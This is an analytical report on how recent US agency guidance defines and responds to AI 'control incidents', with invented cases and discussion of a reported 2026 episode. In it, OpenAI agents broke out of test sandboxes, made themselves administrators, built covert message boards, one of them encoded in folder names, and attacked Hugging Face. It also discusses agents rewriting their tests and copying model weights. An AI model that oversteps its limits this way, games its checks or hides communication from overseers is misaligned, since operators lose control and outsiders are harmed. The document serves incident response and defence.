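A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The definition depends on a few ordinary words that NIST, NSA and CISA mostly leave undefined. A company has to decide whether an event meets this definition before calling any agency.

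### The parts of the definition

A control incident must involve an agent, and an agent must be able to act. If a chatbot that only answers questions gives dangerous medical advice, that is not a control incident, however bad the result.

"One or more" means a single incident can involve any number of agents, such as the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face. But the agencies don't say where one incident ends and the next begins. Someone could count OpenAI's trouble in May, June and July as one incident or several, and any total a company publishes will depend on that choice.

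"Significant" describes the actions, and presumably excludes trivial lapses, such as saving a temporary file in the wrong folder. An action can be significant even if it causes no harm, since a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". For example, an agent that gives itself administrator rights over its own test server, but never uses them, has arguably taken a significant action.

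An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. Read literally, this includes some actions that somebody did ask for. Suppose a company runs an agent for its customers, and a customer asks in good faith for something the company has forbidden. If the agent does it, the action is uninstructed, because the customer is neither the operator nor an adversary. The same is true if an agent switches off a security check while following an installation guide written by a well-meaning programmer. The agencies may not have intended this, but it could come up often because agents regularly read guides and code comments by strangers.

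The limits that the agent breaches can be explicit, like a written instruction or a firewall rule, or implicit, like the unwritten rule that a coding agent must not email the customer list to a stranger. If the definition covered only explicit limits, an action that nobody had thought to forbid would never count as an incident. But the definition also requires the operator to have imposed the limit, and it isn't obvious how an operator can impose a limit without thinking of it.

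On a narrow reading, an implicit limit is one that an outsider could infer from the setup. For example, if a test machine has no network connection, the agent is evidently supposed to stay off the internet. A broader reading would add anything the operator would have forbidden if asked. This covers more of the surprising behavior that worries people about agents. But after an embarrassing event, a company could decide that it had an implicit rule all along or, to avoid reporting the event, that it never had one. Operators can avoid much of this problem by following item 1.3 and giving the agent written instructions on its scope and restrictions.

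An agent that does its assigned job but turns off the activity log undermines oversight while staying within its task. If it enters a database outside the task with the log running, it exceeds the task's scope but leaves oversight intact. Some rules neither limit scope nor protect oversight. For example, an agent that uses slang in reports despite a ban creates a quality problem. A spending cap is harder to classify because it could be part of the task's scope or just a way to protect the budget.

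The document's title mentions only training and evaluation, but the definition also covers agents in use, so a customer's agent can cause a control incident during routine work.

A reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident counts as a near-miss, even if the risk isn't imminent and no agent has misbehaved. The agencies note that near-misses may reveal gaps in an operator's controls, and a gap that an engineer finds in time is as informative as one that an agent has tried to use.

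### When an attacker gives the order

The agencies count an attacker's orders as instruction, and a footnote gives two examples. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the agent will read. The other is an intentionally backdoored model, which somebody has secretly altered to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then do what the attacker wants.

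This is defensible even though an operator whose agent is obeying a stranger has lost control of it. The operator also has an opponent to find and shut out, which security teams already train to do. Raunak and Cihon had drawn much the same line in May. They listed prompt injection among the attacks on AI, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, among the malfunctions.

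Because of the word "intentionally", a model's actions still count as uninstructed if they come from a bad habit it learned by accident in training, such as never giving up on an impossible task.

The agencies say that instructed actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, so an event that includes some instructed actions could still count as one. For example, an attacker's hidden command might tell an agent to send out one file, and the agent might then create an administrator account that the attacker never requested.

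The footnote can be very hard to apply in the first hours of an incident. Suppose a log shows an agent sending files to an unfamiliar server. Until someone has reviewed everything the agent read, the cause could be a planted command or the agent's own attempt to finish its task. A backdoor is even harder to confirm, because investigators might have to find its trigger to prove it exists. Responders will often have to stop the agent before they know which kind of incident it is. The company may also prefer to call the incident an attack, since that is easier to tell customers than that its agent acted on its own.

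### Source and target

In another footnote, the agencies compare control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, as federal law and SP 800-61r3 define them. Under the legal definition, an event qualifies as a cybersecurity incident if, without legal authority, it endangers or is about to endanger the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or a computer system. An event also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

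The agencies define a control incident by its source, which is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a system or information. One event can be both, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. When a person steals a model's weights, the event is only a cybersecurity incident, because the AI is the target and not the source.

A control incident can also happen outside computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that make unauthorized payments, contact outsiders without permission, or misuse physical actuators, such as the motors and valves that software controls. A hypothetical agent running laboratory equipment might heat a sample past its operator's limit to finish the experiment sooner. It would leak no data and knock no system offline, and a security team would see only valid commands from an authorized account.

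The agencies also give the example of an agent exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration caused by human error. This fits the list awkwardly, because exploiting such errors is one of the most common ways to break into a computer. The agencies may have been thinking of openings that require no hacking, such as a purchasing form on which someone forgot to set a maximum.

If an operator writes its agents' limits into a security policy or an acceptable use policy, almost every control incident could also be a cybersecurity incident. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes imminent threats, whereas the Key Practices classify events that only threaten to become control incidents as near-misses. An AI team could therefore record a blocked break-in as a near-miss while the security team records it as an incident.

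### How other definitions treat the same events

The working definition of an AI incident in CISA's 2025 playbook closely follows the first half of the legal definition, with the AI system as the main target. It omits the second half, about violating policies, which would cover the most control incidents.

In May, Nelson described three roles that AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim or target. It can be a deceiver, writing better phishing messages for an attacker or acting as a decoy for a defender. It can also be a force multiplier, for instance by running an attacker's whole campaign or by detecting intrusions for a defender. A deceiver or force multiplier works for somebody, so none of the three roles fits an agent that attacks a company on nobody's behalf, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

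The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents differently from the document it announces. In the press release, agents take "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The document does not require real-world impact, and it refers to limits imposed by the operator, who may not be the user, rather than to anyone's intent. If a user tells an agent to delete all files older than a year and forgets that they include the tax records, deleting those records is outside the user's intent, but the agent did as it was told.

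The table applies four definitions to three invented events.

| Definition | A web page hijacks an agent, which leaks customer data | An agent takes over its developer's own test server, unasked | An agent makes an unauthorized payment from a valid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Practices | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes | Yes, if significant |
| Federal law on cybersecurity incidents | Yes | Yes | Only if it breaks a law or a relevant policy |
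| CISA's playbook | Yes | Doubtful, unless the server is part of an AI system | Probably not |
| NSA's press release | Yes | Doubtful, because the effects stay inside the company | Yes |

A company that read only the press release could misclassify both the hijacking and the server takeover. Misclassifying the server takeover is more serious, because the company might not record it at all but would probably still record the hijacking as a cybersecurity incident. The NSA's examples also all come from computer networks, so a reader might not think of payments or machinery. Where the press release and the document differ, it makes sense to follow the document, because the agencies wrote it jointly and the press release only summarizes it.

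"Control incident" is easy to confuse with "loss of control", which usually means something much worse. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident can be over in minutes, with the operator back in control and nobody hurt.

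The other term is "misalignment incident", which OpenAI used in its training guidelines in September. Misalignment usually means that a model's behavior or goals differ from what its developers wanted. An agent that misreads its task can still cause a control incident, and a model that flatters its users may be misaligned without breaching any limit on its task or oversight.

### Six invented cases

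**A sealed test agent gets online.** An operator believes that a test machine has no internet access, but a colleague has left one setting open, and the agent finds the gap and uses it. This can still be a control incident despite the colleague's mistake, because the agencies list the exploitation of such errors among their examples. Nobody told the agent to go online, and the machine's intended isolation was a limit on the task even if the instructions never mentioned the internet. Whether the case counts therefore depends on whether it was "significant". It clearly was if the agent logged in to another company's server. If the agent ran a routine installation command that happened to get through and fetched one public software library, many operators would close the gap and record a near-miss.

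A research agent reads a web page with a hidden command to send its stored passwords to a certain address, and it obeys. Under the footnote on prompt injection, this is a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. If the agent then deletes its own log without any command to do so, the operator probably has a control incident too, because the deletion is uninstructed and undermines oversight.

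**An operator says "do whatever it takes".** The operator wants a broken website working by morning. The agent finds a colleague's saved password, logs in to the payroll server and deletes files there to free up space. This should count as a control incident, although the agencies don't say how specific an instruction has to be. An action is uninstructed if nobody directed the agent to take *that action*, and nobody directed it to log in to the payroll server. A human contractor with the same order would know not to do this, which is good evidence that the order had an implicit limit, even though one could argue that it authorized every possible means. If the agent had only restarted the website in the middle of the day and annoyed some visitors, the order would probably have covered it.

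**An agent tampers with its tests inside the sandbox.** A developer tells an agent to write a program that passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that anything passes. Nothing has to leave the sandbox for this to be a control incident, but it is unclear whether the tests are the relevant kind of control. If the developer had told the agent not to change them, the agent has breached an explicit limit on the task. If not, one can still argue that tampering with the tests compromises oversight, because people rely on them to check the agent's work.

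The word "significant" also needs limits, because a training run may contain thousands of such tricks, and a team that treated each one as an incident would have little time for anything else. A sensible distinction would be between agents that exploit a badly written test and agents that tamper with the scoring system. A program that memorizes the expected answers is bad work, but it leaves the developer's controls intact. An agent that breaks into the machine that holds the grading code, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, has compromised a security measure. The agencies do not make this distinction, so each developer will have to make its own.

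**A gateway blocks an attempt.** An agent tries to upload a file to an outside storage service, and the network gateway blocks the upload. The control worked, so on the most natural reading the agent hasn't compromised it. But if the operator had a written policy against even trying, the attempt itself breaches that policy. And if the agent took over part of the sandbox to make the attempt, that earlier step could be a control incident by itself.

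If neither applies, the event may be a near-miss, depending on how close it came to being an incident. One refused request, after which the agent goes back to work, carries little risk if the gateway is sound, but three hundred attempts by different methods carry much more, because one of them might eventually succeed. Operators need to decide in advance which attempts count as near-misses. Item 1.8 warns them to expect frequent attempts to exploit weaknesses, and a busy developer could otherwise record more near-misses than anyone can review.

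**One agent directs another.** A coordinating agent tells a sub-agent to copy passwords from a server unrelated to the task. The operator did not give this order. If the coordinator counts as an adversarial source, the sub-agent's action was instructed. That makes little difference to whether this is a control incident, because nobody directed the coordinator to give the order, and one agent's uninstructed actions are enough. If an attacker had hijacked the coordinator to give the order, the whole chain would count as instructed.

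Incidents are harder to classify when the agents belong to different companies. If one company's agent, acting on its own initiative, sends another company's agent a message that makes it hand over data, the first company has a control incident. To the second company, this looks just like prompt injection. Whether the second company also has a control incident depends on whether an "adversarial source" must be a person with hostile intentions or can be any source that works against the operator, and the agencies leave this open.

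### Why severity scores matter

The definition determines whether an event counts as an incident, but an incident team also needs to know how severe the event is. The agencies name two factors in severity, the uninstructed actions themselves and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, and leave a scoring system to future work. In the meantime, in item 2.1 they advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses.

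Since some practices may apply only above a certain severity, these scores help determine whom a company tells and what it does next. Suppose two developers each find that an agent briefly took over an internal server. One scores this as severe, preserves all the evidence and notifies the government. The other scores it as minor and restarts the agent the same afternoon. Both could say they had followed the practices. The missing scale also makes the interpretation of "significant" matter more, because a company that can't be sure minor incidents bring only minor duties has a reason to decide that a doubtful case wasn't an incident at all.

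An existing scale that measures only harm would not solve the problem. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A language model assigns the levels from reports in a public database of AI incidents, and it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. In each category, "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An agent that takes over its developer's monitoring system and goes no further could therefore score "Negligible" in all 13. That is appropriate for a tracker meant to measure harm, but an incident team would want such an event near the top of its list.

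The agencies' two factors are better suited to this because a score can rise with what the agent did as well as with the damage. But an incident can rate high on one factor and low on the other. An agent that submits a false tip through a public web form has affected an outsider without defeating any technical barrier. An agent that disables its own monitor may have affected nobody while removing the operator's means of noticing the next incident. A single score would have to weigh one factor against the other. Two separate scores would avoid that and let a company notify outsiders based on the impact and pause its agents based on what they did.

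Any score will also have to change as investigators learn more. OpenAI's outage of July 4, for instance, turned out to be much more serious when responders found that agents had taken control of the package service. Near-misses may have no impact to measure, so the operator has to estimate what the agent could have reached. For example, the password it almost obtained might have opened a production system or only an empty test account.

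## Whether incidents with no hacker need rules of their own

Under the agencies' definition, an agent's theft of data is a control incident if the agent acted unprompted, but not if an attacker hijacked it. In May, Raunak and Cihon asked participants in NIST's workshop whether existing guidance was sufficient for AI incidents and whether such incidents were "any different". The agencies have since defined a separate kind of incident, but most of what they recommend for it is ordinary computer security. It is therefore still debatable how much the absence of a hacker changes.

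### What changes without an adversary

Richard Werner observed in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* in August that, for years, an "AI-powered attack" usually meant a person using AI, for instance to write better phishing emails. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, worries about AIs that hack systems on their own, "not even maliciously". He thinks this could be the most destabilizing form of AI hacking and expects it to involve far more than computer code.

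A human attacker's motive helps defenders predict other attacks. A gang that wants ransoms will probably attack similar companies in similar ways, so one victim's report can warn the next. The security company Cyderes argues that the Hugging Face breach offered no such pattern, because there was "no actor to attribute" and no campaign that moved from one victim to another. The agents chose Hugging Face for what it was storing, so a company can't estimate its risk by asking who might want to harm it.

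Even when there is no hacker, somebody started the agents, and Hugging Face needed to know who. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Identifying the operator matters as much as identifying a hacker would, and may be more useful, because an operator can turn the agents off.

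The operator may also learn more about motive than a detective usually does. OpenAI and the outside investigators could both read what the agents had written while they reasoned, though they still disagreed about the agents' goals. The victim sees much less. Trend Micro's *Inside the OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident* points out that telemetry, the record of activity that security software collects, shows behavior and not intent, and it advises defenders to focus on what an agent does. That is sensible for a victim, but whether an event counts as a control incident depends on who instructed the agent, and usually only the operator can find that out.

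The absence of a hacker changes the operator's work in ending an incident much more than the victim's. A company that finds a human intruder has to discover every account and hidden program the intruder could use to return, while the intruder tries to stay. An operator can simply stop its own agents, but that doesn't fix whatever made them misbehave. If the same model gets the same impossible task in the same insecure sandbox, it will probably look for a way out again. The agents may also have left behind access that others could use, as OpenAI discovered on July 19. Hugging Face, the victim, had an ordinary intruder to expel, and did so before anyone there knew whose it was.

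Credentials are a problem mainly when an agent works inside its own company. An agent that handles invoices has been given an account, so if it makes a payment nobody wanted, it does so with the right password from the right machine. Trend Micro warns that traditional defenses might miss this, because an agent using its own credentials and tools does not resemble malware. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, compares such agents to employees who misuse their access. Companies already limit what each employee can access and flag unusual activity, and they can do the same with agents, although some of the warning signs that investigators look for in people, such as a grievance or debts, do not apply.

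Trend Micro and Schuett both start from the Hugging Face breach, but it is a poor example of this problem because the agents used other people's leaked credentials, as a human hacker would. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a better example because anyone is allowed to fill in a public form.

Agents also keep going longer than most attackers. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they persist well past the point where a person might ask whether a target is worth the trouble. Many defenses only make a break-in slow and expensive so that the attacker will go elsewhere. That works less well against an agent, because the operator pays for the run, not the agent. The operator can, however, limit how long a run lasts or how much it costs.

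### AI accidents before agents

AI incidents without an attacker are much older than the agents of 2026. In 2021, In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and BNH.AI, a law firm that specialized in AI, analyzed 169 media-reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of them, roughly 160, were unintentional, meaning that they did not involve an attacker.

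The share is probably too high for AI incidents in general. Applicants may complain to a newspaper if a company's hiring software discriminates, but a company may never notice that somebody has copied its model. The figure also does not measure how common control incidents are. Brennen's examples of unintentional failure include discrimination, user error and data drift, in which a model becomes less reliable because the world no longer resembles its training data. Most such cases do not involve an agent escaping. "Unauthorized decisions", another item in the list, comes closest to what the agencies now describe.

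The analysis is still useful as history, because it shows that planning for AI failures with no attacker was not a new idea in October 2026. Incident response in computer security grew up largely around attackers, while the AI failures that became public rarely involved one. In-Q-Tel published a guidebook in 2024 to bridge that gap. Because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, Brennen recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, saying what to do with the system in the meantime. The agencies similarly advise operators to write down their intended responses to defined scenarios (item 1.6).

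Agents have changed the form an accident can take. If an agent takes over a server by accident, the company needs the same security staff who would respond to a hacker, rather than the lawyers and statisticians it would need if a hiring model discriminated.

### How far ordinary security goes

Many security specialists doubt that the absence of a human hacker matters much. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new in the Hugging Face breach, but the individual moves were familiar. It recommends familiar remedies too: giving each account as little access as possible, making credentials expire quickly, and watching for software accounts that behave like a very fast, tireless human. David Weston, who is responsible for agent security at Microsoft, told Nextgov that the methods used in July would challenge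 most organizations, but that the response still comes down to basic practices.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) goes further and blames the recent escapes on faults in test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. OpenAI's record supports much of this. Its staff saw a forbidden message board in June and let the run continue, although stopping it required no new science of AI.

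The Key Practices also support the view that agents don't require a wholly different kind of protection. Of the ten items under practice 1, eight cite a result in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, and a ninth cites NIST's existing guide to incident response. Only item 1.3, on giving agents clear instructions, cites neither. The agencies would have struggled to find so many matches if existing guidance didn't largely apply to agents.

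Even when an incident fits an old category, a company's existing tools may not be good enough. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Installing every available update would not have closed those holes, because nobody had written updates for them yet. Companies ordinarily deal with this by adding more barriers behind the first one. But a test environment now needs enough barriers to hold a system that finds new holes by itself, and few companies have ever deliberately kept such a system on their own network. The agencies write that control incidents go beyond established practice because agents act autonomously and unpredictably, so the same agent with the same task may act differently on each run.

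One expert told Nextgov that an agent is "just a fast hacker", without a moral compass, that will do what its user has told it to do. The claim about following instructions doesn't fit a control incident. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a company that checked only its instructions for danger would have found little to worry about.

Some of the argument is about a different question, whether AI could take over the internet or kill everyone. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the hacks seriously but complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet.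 Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that the warning leaves out how the agents would break in, how the network would survive and how it would escape the police.

These are fair questions about Amodei's forecast, but the case for the Key Practices doesn't depend on it. An agent that spends a company's money without permission is a problem even if the internet is safe.

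Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist essentially only in data centers. This is a good reply to the idea that a model could hide on thousands of home computers, but a weaker one to item 1.4, in which the agencies ask operators to look both for ways of copying a model's weights and for ways of running a model unmonitored. An agent that started unmonitored copies in its developer's own data center would not have to move anywhere, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face never needed to leave OpenAI's hardware either.

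These experts generally don't want the government to stay away, either. Several of those Johnson interviewed criticized the lack of federal oversight and of truly independent review. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, accepts that stronger controls will mean giving up some speed and capability. Klonick (2026) is wary of regulation for another reason, warning in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. The agencies avoid at least one version of this mistake. They name the AI system as the source of a control incident, which could have excused the company, but they address their advice to the company.

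### Security failure or alignment failure

AI safety researchers tend to focus on what the model did with its opportunity. A security gap explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but many programs run on systems with similar gaps and never exploit them. Epoch AI stresses that the model *chose* an act that would have been a serious crime for a human, in order to cheat on a test. On this reading, the incident is a failure of alignment, and better security would only postpone further incidents.

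In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, points to attacks by AI agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking site and an Australian government healthcare site, all of which came to light after the Hugging Face breach. It agrees that none did significant damage, but it expects smarter systems to be capable of much more and thinks that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

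The July evidence supports part of this view. The agents that joined the attack knew that it was wrong, so ignorance of the rules can't be the explanation. The evidence gives less support to a forecast of catastrophe, because most of the activity came from one unreleased model on an unusual test. Small incidents show that a tendency exists, but not how quickly it will grow or whether controls will keep up.

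Kapoor and Narayanan try to combine the two readings in their September essay. They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But they do not think that applying 30-year-old methods to a new field is enough. They think AI control, meaning the security of agents that may misbehave, is an unsolved problem, and that today's methods will fall behind unless companies and researchers invest in better ones.

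They agree with the safety community that new policy is urgent, but they would spend additional money on control rather than alignment because they think rogue agents are not inherently catastrophic. They want society to defend against specific dangers one by one, including biological weapons and hacking, which is an urgent risk because agents can carry it out by themselves. They ask for research on control, tools that make existing research usable, and changes within companies so that people actually use those tools. The call for changes within companies applies particularly well to OpenAI's handling of its June and July alerts.

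The agencies end up close to this position. They apply security methods to a category taken from the safety debate, where the central fear is an AI that acts against human oversight without anyone directing it. None of the ten practices covers training a model to behave better, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's order of priorities and leaves the safety researchers' main concern to others. That limit is reasonable for a guide to incident response, but a developer could follow all ten practices and keep producing models that try to escape their controls.

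Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, the stages on which the Key Practices concentrate. They may still be too optimistic in taking comfort that agents' bad behavior became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. OpenAI needed nine days to discover the breach, and the outside investigators found altered commands in some of the logs. People are also more likely to catch agents that hide their traces badly. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't detect.

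The safety researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If that happens, monitors that read an agent's reasoning will miss more, and operators responding to an incident will have to rely on records of what the agent did.

### Where separate rules would help

Companies can put control incidents in their own category without creating a separate procedure for them. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), published three days after NIST posted the Key Practices, advises companies against a standalone plan for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, thinks a second process would create unnecessary burden and confusion in a large company. He would add a sub-procedure to the existing plan and keep the same leaders, method of choosing a crisis commander and outside suppliers. Most of his examples concern poisoned training data, unsafe output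 or biased decisions, but the advice suits control incidents even better, since responders often have to act before they know whether an attacker is involved.

The category becomes useful once the agent has stopped. If somebody planted a command, the team has to find the source and warn others who may read it. If nobody did, the team has to find other runs that use the same model and setup, and decide whether to pause them too. To tell the two cases apart, the team needs evidence that investigators might not ordinarily save. Hengesbaugh lists prompts, outputs, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls, all of which can disappear quickly.

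The argument for new legal rules is stronger than the argument for new technical ones, because rules built around attackers leave a gap when there is nobody to prosecute. Kapoor and Narayanan would fill that gap by having policymakers make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up a system for reporting incidents, even though he considers their causes old and preventable. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it may also give it a reason to keep quiet about an escape that no outsider noticed. A reporting duty would address that problem if it covered agents' uninstructed actions as well as attacks, and applied even when nobody had been hurt.

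Neither proposal would quickly help victims who don't know whose agents broke into their systems. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask operators to set up channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents (item 2.3), but a victim has to know which company's channel to use. Hugging Face spent the days after its breach not knowing whose agents were responsible.

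## Preparing before an agent runs (practices 1 and 2)

Practice 1 covers the technical limits on an agent, and practice 2 covers the people who have to respond when those limits fail. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to have both in place before an agent starts work.

Most items have a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Item 1.7, on stopping an agent quickly, has the code RS.MI-01, from the framework's Respond function. It still fits under "Prepare" because an operator has to build the off switch before needing it.

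An item with a code can still include new measures. Item 1.4 has two codes, but few security teams have had to stop a program from copying its own model. The agencies don't mark which measures are new, so the sorting in this table is approximate.

| Item | Measure | Ordinary security or new for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Give an agent only the access its task needs | Ordinary |
| 1.2 | Use fresh machines for each run and restrict how agents communicate | Fresh machines are ordinary, restrictions on agents' communication are mostly new |
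| 1.3 | Tell the agent the scope and limits of its task | New |
| 1.4 | Close off ways to stay in a system, copy the model or run it unmonitored | Ordinary for intruders, new for models |
| 1.5 | Restrict and monitor network access | Ordinary |
| 1.6 | Decide on responses in advance and automate them | Ordinary method, new scenarios |
| 1.7 | Be able to stop an agent quickly | Ordinary |
| 1.8 | Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often | New, because the operator's own software is the attacker |
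| 1.9 | Test the controls by attacking them | Ordinary with people, new with AI |
| 1.10 | Follow good engineering practice | Ordinary |
| 2.1 | Define incidents and near-misses | Ordinary method, new criteria |
| 2.2 | Run drills | Ordinary |
| 2.3 | Let outsiders report incidents | Ordinary |
| 2.4 | Work with independent auditors and evaluators | Ordinary for security audits, new for tests of models |

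### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege (item 1.1) is the rule that an account should have only the access its job requires. An agent that fixes bugs in one program needs to read and change that program's code, but it doesn't need access to the payroll database. Without a login to that database, it can't damage payroll records just by misunderstanding its task.

The rule is hard to apply to unlisted accounts. AI systems create many logins for software rather than people, such as service accounts and the keys that one program uses to call another. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) warns that these logins never appear in the inventories that incident teams rely on. Saul, who manages the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents, recommends giving each login a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it.

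An agent may also increase its own access. On June 26, agents at OpenAI made themselves administrators by exploiting a flaw in how the shared package service renewed login tokens, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Permissions can fail when the software that enforces them has a flaw, so an operator needs other barriers too.

One of these is an allowlist (item 1.5), which names the destinations an agent may contact and blocks all others. A blocklist names only the forbidden destinations, so the agent can still reach any site nobody thought to list. The allowed traffic passes through the monitored gateway, where the operator can record it and cut it off.

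An allowlist can permit more than its author realizes. OpenAI's sandboxes could contact the package service, which could contact the internet to download software. The agents got the service to send requests for them, so they reached outside websites without connecting to any directly. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery. To prevent it, an operator has to check what each permitted service can itself reach. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough for an agent to reach the internet.

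### Keeping runs apart

Single-use infrastructure (item 1.2) means computers, usually virtual ones, that the operator creates for one run and deletes afterwards. Deleting them also removes any password, program or note an agent left there. This doesn't help with services that many runs share, such as the package service that held OpenAI's message board. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment.

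Item 1.2 also covers communication between agents. Developers can't forbid it outright, because they train some agents to divide up a task and talk to each other. OpenAI believes this training led to the unauthorized communication, as agents that had learned to work together looked for other channels when they had no official one.

Such a channel can be hard to recognize, because agents can use anything that one can write and another can read, including a web address in a shared index. OpenAI wiped the first message board when it rebuilt the package service, and agents made a new one by encoding messages in folder names. An operator who looks only for messaging tools will miss channels like these.

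Messages can also change what an agent treats as permitted. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't include that. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to give it. If the agents had been unable to communicate, the first might not have gone ahead.

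Item 1.4 covers what can outlast a run or escape the operator's view. Persistence mechanisms include hidden administrator accounts and programs that restart themselves. A copy of the model weights is harder to deal with, because the operator can't switch it off once it is on an outside machine. The weight files are large, so a limit on outgoing data slows the copying and makes it easier to notice.

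The same item covers unmonitored inference. Inference is running a trained model to get output. An agent that found a key to its developer's model service could use the key to start more copies of the model outside the monitored run.

### Written limits and ways to stop

The agencies advise operators to tell agents the scope of the task and any "rules of engagement" (item 1.3). Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, use this phrase for the agreement on what they may attack and when they must stop.

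Instructions can't restrict an agent the way a firewall can. Many of the July agents identified the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI had also described a new model that looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's example came from a test in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Still, instructions probably have some effect. Some agents read the July message board and refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. OpenAI's experiments with its commercial software and standing instructions also suggest this, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

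Item 1.3 does not cover what an agent should do if its task turns out to be impossible. Operators could add this with little effort, and it would address the situation that led to most of the July activity. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. An operator using someone else's model can at least write in the instructions that giving up is acceptable.

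A control policy (item 1.6) sets out in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, and the agencies want software to enforce it automatically. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes such a rule at OpenAI, under which a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a training run must also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

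With an automatic pause, a run stays paused unless someone decides to let it continue. But this would not have helped on June 27, when OpenAI's staff answered the alert and let the run continue. For such cases, the policy also has to specify which findings require a stop, regardless of what the person on call thinks of them.

Item 1.7 recommends having ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Blocking cuts off a particular action or connection, containing isolates the agent from other systems, and terminating ends the run. OpenAI can now halt the output of models in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. Even halting output this fast doesn't help with an incident that nobody has noticed, because the 35 seconds start with the order.

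Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Saul describes companies that improvise during an incident and kill an agent, corrupting data that other systems depend on, or isolate a database and take down a live service. Sometimes the shutdown does more harm than the attacker. Saul recommends that companies work out beforehand how to stop each component, how much that would harm the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. The advice is for companies with agents in live products. Fewer people depend on a training run from hour to hour, so a developer can usually stop it sooner.

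Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, worries about excessive shutdowns for another reason. It argues that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 don't adequately address AI systems whose reasons for acting are hidden and whose abnormal behavior is hard to control. Responders who can't tell how far an incident has spread may then suspend everything. Single-use machines and separate runs reduce this problem because an operator can stop one run without affecting the others.

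### Testing the controls by attacking them

Defenders already assume that attackers outside the network will look for weaknesses. Item 1.8 extends this assumption to software the organization runs on purpose. There was less need for this until recently. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, while the newer model often kept trying.

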